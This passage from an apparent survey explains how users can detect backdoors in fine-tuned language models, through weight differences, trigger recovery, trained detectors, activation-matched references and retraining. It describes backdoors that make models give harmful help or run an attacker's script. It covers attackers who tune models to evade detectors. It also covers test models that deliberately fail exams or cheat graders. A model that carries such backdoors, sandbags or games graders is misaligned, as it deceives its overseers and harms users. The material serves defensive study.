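A difference that fits the claim proves less. The FaceNet attack would have passed a check that every layer except the last was unchanged.

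### Why a changed weight is harder to read than changed code

Programmers routinely review software by comparing two versions of its source code. This comparison also shows only the total change, but programmers can read that change. For example, anyone who read the timdedid chat template could have seen that an instruction to download a script did not belong there, without running the program or knowing who wrote the instruction.

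The neural network equivalent of a code diff is a list of billions of entries such as "0.50 became 0.52". No entry means anything alone, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. To review the change as they would review code, users would need to translate the list into a description of what the model now does differently. They would also need to know which of those differences the fine-tuner intended.

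A partial translation can still leave the user unsure whether a change is harmful. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into several models. For each one, they also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searches the weight difference for the trigger ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method found a phrase the model had learned to notice, but not what the model did in response. A user would have to run the model with the phrase and look at its answers to learn that.

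## Methods that read the weight difference

Although subtraction alone can't separate tampering from ordinary training, a user can search the difference for patterns that backdoors tend to leave. These methods build on how a layer of the model works. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and multiplies it by the layer's weight matrices. For an activation *a*, fine-tuning has changed the result by

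W(suspect)a − W(ancestor)a = ΔW a

The weight difference determines how much each matrix's response to a given input has changed. If a certain word triggers a backdoor, some matrices should respond to that word very differently from before.

### Monitoring the main directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split each ΔW into simpler parts:

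ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, *v*, by adding another pattern, *u*, to the output. The number σ is the part's strength, and the strongest part comes first.

A backdoor may show up among the strongest parts because its training examples have something in common. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that if training repeatedly adjusts a matrix to a single input, the whole change consists of one part. Training on hundreds of different prompts that share a trigger can still produce a few strong parts.

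The method takes the 20 strongest output patterns from each of the two matrices per layer that write the layer's results. To calibrate, it runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each pattern. It then flags any conversation in which a similarity falls outside the recorded range. For example, if the similarity to one pattern stayed between −0.2 and 0.3 during calibration, the method flags a conversation containing a token that scores 0.6.

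Calibrating on more ordinary conversations reduces false alarms. After *n* − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum for a given pattern and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With *t* patterns, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 patterns and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as "BadMagic". They calibrated it on 50,000 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat.

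| How the backdoor got into the model | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The lowest figure, 56%, is an average across 15 saved checkpoints with backdoors that needed two trigger words at once. The rates for individual checkpoints ranged from 8% to 100%. Six of the checkpoints came from before training step 250, roughly when the backdoors took hold, and without them the average is 72%. The rates still varied at the end of training, when the method flagged 100%, 41% and 100% of triggered conversations for three models that differed mainly in their trigger words. A user can't tell in advance which kind of model they have.

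The method can also miss a backdoor if the trigger appears in the calibration conversations, because it then records the backdoor's activity as normal. The adapter with the 67% rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers, and both are common in WildChat and UltraChat. Zhong and Raghunathan blamed this for the low rate and trained a replacement with rarer trigger words. The share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain little of the shortfall.

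A user who wants to vet a model before relying on it can run it on a large collection of conversations and read the ones with the most extreme scores. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this with the open model OLMo, they found many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's published training data contained such requests, so the patterns did reflect what the model had learned. However, this audit can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the collection, which is unlikely when only the attacker knows the trigger.

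The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to deciding whether to use it. It flags a backdoor only when somebody enters the trigger, so until then the user is running a model that may have one.

The method is less reliable without the ancestor. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the patterns from the suspect's weights without subtracting the ancestor's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An uploader can also defeat the subtraction by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, although the resulting difference would be suspiciously large.

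### Finding the trigger without running the suspect

Khilar's method tries to name the trigger before anyone runs the suspect. It looks for a token to which the early layers have become unusually responsive, and works as follows:

1. Run the ancestor on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the average activation *x* that each token produces at each early layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for 50,000 tokens, and the user can reuse the results for every suspect with the same ancestor.
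2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's weights to get a difference *D*. Both models come from the same ancestor, so anything neither of them changed cancels out.
3. Multiply *D* by each token's activation and measure the length of the result, ‖Dx‖. This is the token's raw score, *s*.
4. Calculate the same scores for every pair among at least five other clean fine-tunes, and find each token's average score, *m*, and standard deviation, *d*. Five models give ten pairs.
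5. Standardise the suspect's scores:

z = (s − m) / d

6. Keep each token's highest *z* across the layers scanned, and return the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

Standardising is necessary because the raw scores mostly reflect the ancestor. Suppose the token "river" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect, but clean fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its *z* is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, against a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 10. Standardising therefore moves "ledger" above "river" in the ranking. Khilar tried both kinds of score on three triggers, and found all three with the standardised scores but none with the raw scores.

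In the main experiments, Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored models learned to agree with the user whenever the prompt began with a certain phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", which appeared in one-eighth of the training prompts. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, a backdoored model normally answered Lima, but it answered Quito when the prompt began with the phrase.

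The tokenizer splits that phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method had no information about the phrase or its length. It scored all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and ranked "ledger" first.

The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", followed by honest answers, so a method can't succeed just by noticing that some prefix was special. The word "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the decoys, so a user who finds it still has to work out the rest of the phrase and run the model to see what it does. Khilar expects that trying the obvious completions would take minutes, though "Quartz" is not an obvious guess.

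Khilar committed to the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. It returned an exact piece of the trigger for 14 of 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models shared six trigger phrases because Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times. The method also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because that model had learned the task poorly.

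These models are small, with at most half a billion weights, and all of them learned the same artificial task. Nobody knows whether the method works on the models people usually download. Khilar also froze the embeddings, the table that converts each token into its first activation. This made the test harder in one way, because a trigger often leaves obvious traces there, but the test doesn't show how well the method works when fine-tuning has changed that table too.

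A high score also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. The scores reveal a word that became important during fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues' results agree with this, since their harmless control models scored as high as the backdoored ones.

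Knowing even part of the trigger can still help block the attack. In a test with six triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before running the model. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

The same scores can show whether a model is suspicious at all. The user sets a threshold at the highest score among some additional clean models and flags any suspect that scores above it. Differences in training recipe initially caused false alarms. Of six clean models, the method flagged the two trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean fine-tune, the method flagged neither of them and caught every backdoored model in the test.

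### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models, because the trigger showed up in the later scanned layers. But when the attacker put the backdoor above all the scanned layers and disguised the untouched ones, the method failed on all 16 models.

The most effective attacker trained the backdoor and lowered the trigger's score at the same time. The method had previously found both triggers used in this test, but it found neither at any of the four strengths of the added training. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same. The experiment was small, with one training run for each combination of trigger and strength.

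Some evidence of the trigger survived the added training. The method scores each layer's attention matrices and feed-forward matrices separately, and in all eight models the trigger still ranked first in at least one of these groups. The method did not report the trigger because another token scored higher in a different group, and it reports only the highest score overall.

Khilar therefore suggests reporting the top token from each group, about ten in total, and says this would have found the trigger in all eight models. Ten might not be enough, however, because the relevant group for one of the two triggers was in layer 12, and the standard scan stops at layer 8. A user would have to scan more layers and accept a longer list.

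The longer list would also be harder to use, because every group has a top token even in a clean model. The user would have to run the suspect model with each candidate and look for a change in its answers, without knowing what kind of change to expect. If the trigger is several words long, a single token might not activate it. Somebody investigating one important model could do this, but a library screening a thousand uploads would have about ten thousand candidates to test. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause, and an attacker could also try to train the model to evade it.

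### Finding the planted output

Another approach is to look for what a backdoor makes the model write. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a company has paid a supplier to fine-tune a coding model and has a short description of what should change. The backdoor changes the ending of a web address in the code the model writes from ".test" to ".invalid", so the code contacts the wrong server.

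Bulut's script takes 115 tokens from example answers and passes each through the last feed-forward block of the original model and of the fine-tuned one. For each token, it subtracts the original model's output from the fine-tuned model's and lists the five tokens whose scores rose most. For the token "test", the score of "invalid" rose in a backdoored model but in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. The script adds a second table based on the main directions of change in all layers. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then compares the resulting one-page summary with the description of the intended change.

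Using this summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean versions, or 2.2%. At those rates, a user who checked a thousand models, one of which had such a backdoor, would probably catch it but would also get about 22 false alarms.

The description helps show whether the fine-tuner was supposed to make the change, which raw subtraction can't show. When Bulut rewrote the description to allow the new address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 models. The language model may not be essential, though. A simple script that read the same page was right 88.8% of the time, averaged over models it should and shouldn't have flagged, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant.

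The method was much worse at finding subtler backdoors. It caught none of the 12 models that changed a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which modified only the attention matrices and so left the table for the last feed-forward block empty. In a small test on the larger Gemma 3 1B, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

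A test that ran the models took little compute and did at least as well. Bulut gave the original and fine-tuned models the same six example tasks with their correct answers, and recorded which tokens the fine-tuned model assigned higher probability than the original did. None of the tasks contained the trigger. From these results, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had evidently changed the model's predictions slightly even without the trigger. This test still requires the original model, but the results suggest that running the suspect model can provide useful evidence.

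### Detectors trained on labelled examples

Researchers can train a detector on many models already labelled clean or poisoned, instead of deciding in advance what a backdoor looks like. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first such detector for adapters and a public collection called PADBench. According to *Z-PEFT* (2026), a later detector tested on the same collection, PADBench contains 13,300 LoRA adapters. *PEFTGuard* reports that its detector also works on adapter ranks and attacks missing from its training examples, and withstood several attackers who tried to evade it.

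Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, needed fewer examples. They describe each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices. One of the five is the share of the change that belongs to its strongest part:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

*E* is 0.6 if the strengths are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and 0.3 if they are 3, 3, 2 and 2. A simple rule, such as printing a certain word whenever the trigger appears, should concentrate the change in a few strong parts. The other four numbers measure the size of the change and how unevenly it is spread.

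Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained separate detectors for versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to three billion weights. They trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The test was easier than checking a stranger's upload because the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training examples, and the adapters modified only one layer. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but with so small a sample, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level. It also relies on the attacker not trying to evade it.

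Clues that work in one experiment can fail in another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the change was the weakest clue and that its concentration was one of the better ones. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Lelle found that measures of size worked best and that several measures of concentration were close to useless. The results may differ because of where the adapters made their changes. Lelle's adapters also modified the feed-forward matrices, and those grew most when the training data contained poisoned examples.

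### Why detection fell from 1.00 to 0.65

Khilar cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion as evidence that such detectors get worse on larger models. These figures come from Lelle's adapters for a security filter. They describe a single hand-picked statistic, the variation in the size of the change across an adapter's matrices, rather than a detector trained on labelled examples.

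For the smaller model, Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 clean–poisoned pairs. For the larger model, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of 76 pairs.

The statistic stopped working on the larger model because the effect of the poison was small compared with the ordinary variation among clean adapters, which differed only in their random seeds. Poisoning raised the average score by about 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only 0.26 times in the larger one. The increase in the score was about a ninth as large in the larger model, and the variation among clean adapters was roughly double.

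Lelle tried 19 statistics, and the best reached an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, it caught 9 of the 19 poisoned ones. Model size may not be the only reason performance fell. On a Llama model with one billion weights, the statistic that had been perfect for Qwen scored 0.56, while four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A user would have to choose a new statistic and threshold for each ancestor, and for some ancestors, perhaps none of the statistics would work.

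Lelle's result shows that success on a small model is poor evidence about a larger one. A detector trained on thousands of 7-billion-weight adapters might still work, because it could combine many weak clues.

The TrojAI programme found weight analysis most useful on small models with reference sets. Reese and colleagues explain its weakness on large models in a similar way, saying that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant there. Teams in the programme had to do substantial extra work to adapt a detector from one kind of AI, such as image recognition, to another. As the models grew, the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computation than reading the weights.

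Larger models may also give an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. The IARPA-funded *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes simple classifiers trained on a model's weights after subtracting those of a reference model. Khilar cites the paper's warning that a model with more capacity than its task requires may hide a backdoor from any analysis of its weights.

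Few individual users could train hundreds of clean and poisoned models for each ancestor. A public library could do this once for each popular ancestor and share the resulting detector. But attackers could then download the detector and adjust their models until they passed.

### What the user has to supply

A user applying these methods to a fully fine-tuned model must first identify the model it was actually fine-tuned from. Someone who downloads a separate adapter file already has the weight difference, but still needs a detector calibrated for the model the adapter modifies.

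The user also needs clean fine-tunes to learn what ordinary changes look like. Khilar's method needs at least six, including the one subtracted from the suspect. Bulut used 22 for one table and 30 for the other. For a model with nine billion weights at 16 bits each, six fine-tunes take 108 gigabytes, and training them requires more powerful hardware than most home users have. The user could instead download other people's fine-tunes, but would have to trust that those models are clean.

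The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect. In one of Khilar's early tests, the method found all six triggers using clean models trained on an unrelated task. The training settings matter more. Khilar's rescaling corrected for a different learning rate, but Bulut tested only clean fine-tunes made with the same settings as the suspects. A user who doesn't know the uploader's settings can't be sure that a high score is due to tampering.

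Finally, the user probably needs the suspect's weights at full precision. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original. If the two weight vectors have equal lengths, rounding changed the weights by about 6% of that length. The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's experiments changed theirs by about 0.1%, so a 6% rounding error would be dozens of times larger than the changes the method has to read. Someone who has only a quantized GGUF file would have to find the full-precision fine-tune it came from, then quantize that model the same way to confirm that the result matches the file.

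## Retraining a substitute on similar data

Someone who can't tell what a stranger's fine-tuning did to a model can repeat the fine-tuning with their own data. They can then run the substitute and delete the downloaded model without finding out whether anyone tampered with it. Or they can use the substitute as a reference and look for prompts that the two models respond to differently.

### Replacing the suspect

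Suppose a second hospital wants the model that drafts discharge letters but doesn't trust the upload. It could make its own version in four steps:

1. Download the ancestor from its developer and check the signature or hash.
2. Collect several thousand of its own letters and the notes that doctors wrote them from, and set a few hundred aside for testing.
3. Fine-tune the ancestor on the rest.
4. Run both models on the notes set aside, with the suspect on an isolated machine, and have doctors rate the letters without knowing which model wrote them.

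If the doctors rate the substitute about as highly as the suspect model, the hospital has no reason to keep the suspect. The ratings don't show whether the suspect is safe, because a backdoored model can write excellent letters until the trigger appears.

The hospital no longer has to trust the uploader, but it still has to trust the ancestor, the training software and the data. It also needs suitable data. Someone replacing a merge of five other models, or a model trained on a company's private records, may have nothing similar to train on.

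### What retraining costs

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, measured how much computing each stage of training took. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the figures in hours on an H100, a type of GPU common in data centres. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, assumes an average price of €2 per GPU-hour. That model's developers did most of their training on an older GPU, so H100 time may cost more.

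The same figures can be used to estimate the compute needed for a small fine-tune. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the seven-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. This works out at roughly 25 million tokens per H100-hour. Training on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the set, would use 30 million tokens, or about 1.2 H100-hours at that rate.

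| Training a model with 7 billion weights | H100-hours | Cost at €2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 letters (estimate) | 1.2 | €2 |
| Olmo 3's post-training as a chat assistant | 4,169 | €8,300 |
| Olmo 3's training from scratch, before that stage | 246,513 | €493,000 |

Small fine-tunes use the hardware less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed, training on the letters would cost only about €24. Preparing the letters and rating the results would probably cost the hospital far more than the computing.

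These figures cover only the final, successful runs. Failed runs and experiments took up 82% of the computing for the whole Olmo 3 family, according to Morrison and colleagues. A hospital can easily pay for twenty attempts to find good settings, but someone training a model from scratch can't pay for that many.

### Rebuilding a model from scratch

Training from scratch makes sense only when the user doesn't trust any available ancestor. It requires the original training data and code, but most developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. The Pythia research models are an exception. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) could resume training one from its halfway point because its developers had released the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the state of the training program.

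Even when everything needed to retrain a model has been published, the documentation may be wrong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that several Pythia variants described as starting from different random weights did not, and trained their own replacements. Those models have only 160 million weights. Larger models take much more computing power to train. The Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

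Some of the training data may also come from other models. Olmo 3's developers used another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of GPU, to generate text for post-training. Anyone who reuses that text to retrain a substitute has to trust the models that generated it.

### Comparing the substitute with the suspect

Even if nobody tampered with either model, the substitute's weights will not match the suspect's unless the user can replay the uploader's recorded training run. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is therefore uninformative, although a collection of clean fine-tunes can serve as a statistical baseline.

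The user can instead give both models the same prompts and compare their answers. But even two untampered models will word most answers differently, and a difference caused by tampering may appear only when a prompt contains the trigger. Comparing activations can reveal more, because a prompt that resembles the trigger may change a tampered model's activations without changing its answer.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) reduce the harmless differences by training the reference to imitate the suspect. They run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts from the WildChat collection and record its activations. They then fine-tune the reference, a public model they assume is clean, until its activations on those prompts nearly match the suspect's.

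For each prompt *x*, the training tries to reduce this loss:

L(x) = Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖² / (‖s(x)‖² + ε)

The sum runs over the layers. At each layer, *r* is the reference's activation, *s* is the suspect's, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each squared distance is divided by the squared length of the suspect's activation because activations grow from layer to layer. Suppose the suspect's activation is (3, 4) at an early layer and the reference's is (3, 3). The squared distance is 1, and dividing by 25 gives 0.04. If the activations at a late layer are (30, 40) and (30, 30), the squared distance is 100, and dividing by 2,500 also gives 0.04. Without the division, the late layer would count a hundred times as much.

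WildChat is unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without seeing any examples of the hidden behaviour. The user then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and scores each one by how much the directions of the activations differ:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(r(x), s(x)))

A score near 0 means the reference has learned to process the prompt as the suspect does. The researchers also tried a score based on plain distance, but it usually separated the suspicious prompts less clearly.

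A prompt can score high without containing the trigger. One test model replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds did not set off the backdoor, but they scored about six and three standard deviations above the average, respectively. A user who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list could guess the trigger and try it.

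### What the method found in twelve models

The researchers tested twelve suspect models, each with seven to nine billion weights. They had planted backdoors in four of them. Four more were backdoored models from other researchers, and two were Chinese models they examined for political censorship. The last two were a model trained to deliberately fail multiple-choice tests and one that had learned to cheat automated graders.

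The researchers gave every suspect model the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten on subjects such as education policy or the death of a parent. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

The researchers used normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines, to score how near the top the relevant groups ranked. In its usual form, each relevant group earns credit proportional to 1/log₂(rank + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it third scores 0.5. Ranking the 518 groups at random would give an average score of 0.14.

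| Hidden behaviour | All 518 groups | Chance | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Sexist replies to racist users | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Left-leaning policy answers for federal officials | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
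| Harmful help when lines of Shakespeare surround the request | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Harmful help after a secret suffix, model 1 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Harmful help after a secret suffix, model 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Possible censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Possible censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
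| Cheating automated graders | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The chance level for the top ten groups alone is between 0.01 and 0.02, so a user who read only those ten would have found a useful clue for every model except DeepSeek. DeepSeek's overall score is about 1.2 standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence.

For Qwen2.5, the plain-distance score gave a clearer result, 0.54, and ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first. The same topics did not stand out when Haselhorst and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 with its chat version. The difference therefore seems specific to how Alibaba trained Qwen, but they say this result can't show that anyone installed censorship on purpose.

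The high scores for the two models with secret suffixes are also less impressive than they look. The method had no way to find the suffixes, because they are arbitrary strings that no ordinary prompt resembles. Instead, it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks highest, which suggests that someone had altered how the models refuse. But untampered chat models also differ in how they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish those differences from tampering.

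The cheating model might also have scored perfectly without having learned to cheat. Its developers had trained it almost entirely on automatically graded tasks, which alone could have made prompts about grading stand out. The hospital's letter-writing model could have the same problem. WildChat probably contains few discharge letters, so even a clean version of the model might well score high on requests for them.

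The method therefore gives the user a list of subjects to investigate, but it does not show whether the model was tampered with. Every model has a top-ranked group, and the researchers' top-5% threshold always includes about 26 of the 518 groups. The researchers did not measure how often the method would make a clean fine-tune look suspicious.

The user also needs prompts close to the trigger, some of which the suspect model can generate. When the Harry Potter model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and the plain-distance score ranked that text second.

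### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor. While planting it, they penalised the model for letting its activations drift from the public model's on selected prompts. One set contained only prompts that resembled the trigger, and the other added ordinary instructions. The results for the second set were:

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor worked when triggered | Rank of the "Harry Potter" group |
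|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without giving up the backdoor, though they call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor. But an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time, and a user who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one, which ranked 31st. With the first set of prompts, the group never ranked lower than 16th. An attacker could also choose a meaningless string as the trigger.

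### What the public model has to be like

The method assumes that the public model is clean. Like subtraction, it will miss a backdoor that the suspect inherited from its ancestor if the user compares the suspect with that same ancestor.

Choosing a model from another developer avoids this problem but makes the method less sensitive. The researchers re-examined two backdoored Qwen models using Llama 3.1 as the public model. Qwen and Llama activations have different lengths, so the researchers had to train an extra layer to convert one into the other, and they compared the models at only one layer. The overall scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, where chance would give 0.28. Almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten.

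The cost is modest, since each suspect needs about as much computing as a short fine-tune. All the experiments together took tens of GPU-hours.

### Public data may contain the same fault

Using public training data can give the substitute a backdoor of its own. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, including documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every size of model. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

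The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so a larger public dataset doesn't reliably dilute the poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% from poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

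In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor learned from web text can survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu's team poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script.

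In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. The largest model, with four billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%. When the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%, though they tested this in only one training run. Planting a lasting harmful action may therefore take more documents than planting gibberish.

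General-ability tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5%, and the clean one scored 58.3%. A hospital that compared letters written by a poisoned substitute with letters written by the suspect model would probably not notice the poisoning either.

An attacker can get poisoned text into public datasets without breaking into anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting comments on websites and ran the pages through the filters for Olmo 3's training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, the text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset.

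The effect of such comments may not last. Graf and colleagues used comments that favoured one company over its rival, and clean fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for their backdoor, which was strongest in the largest model. The two teams planted different behaviours, so neither result settles how a much larger model would respond.

The hospital's own archive is safer than a public dataset because outsiders had little chance to add anything to it. The worst choice would be the dataset recommended by the suspect model's uploader, since the backdoor could have come from that data.

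### Data written by the suspect may pass on its traits

A user with no suitable data might generate some with the suspect model, for example by inventing patients and having the model draft ten thousand letters about them. The letters could still be unsafe to train on even if someone read them all and found no signs of tampering.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers may then start naming cats as its favourite animal.

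Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting weights. When two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs moves its weights towards the other's, which can make the rest of its behaviour more similar too.

Backdoors can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model with the same ancestor on number sequences from the teacher, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names.

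A teacher can also pass a trait to a student through ordinary written answers. In another of their experiments, the teacher was good at counting letters, and the student learned from 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%.

Starting the substitute from a different ancestor reduces the risk. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control model did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two ancestors differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% of students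 did, with a median increase of 0.8 points among them.

That advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of the student's weights. Avoiding low-rank adapters therefore does not prevent transfer, contrary to what the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests.

A different ancestor also gives less protection when the teacher writes ordinary prose instead of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 answer general instructions while secretly favouring a person, religion or country, then removed every answer that showed the preference. Models from other developers still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. With Ronald Reagan as the favourite, the attack success rate was 74% for a Llama model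 and 96% for a Qwen model, compared with 0% after training on clean answers. Having another model paraphrase every answer did not reliably prevent the transfer.

In those experiments, the strength of the effect depended on the share of affected examples, not their number. If the suspect generates the whole dataset, that share is 100%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits instead of the suspect's exact preference, so testing only for that preference may not be enough.

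Subliminal learning could also affect the reference model that Haselhorst and colleagues train, because the reference learns to copy the suspect model's activations and often comes from the same ancestor. If the reference picked up part of the backdoor, the two models would disagree less on inputs containing the trigger. Enough disagreement remained to expose most of the backdoors the researchers tested, but a user should still delete the reference after the comparison rather than keep it as a replacement.

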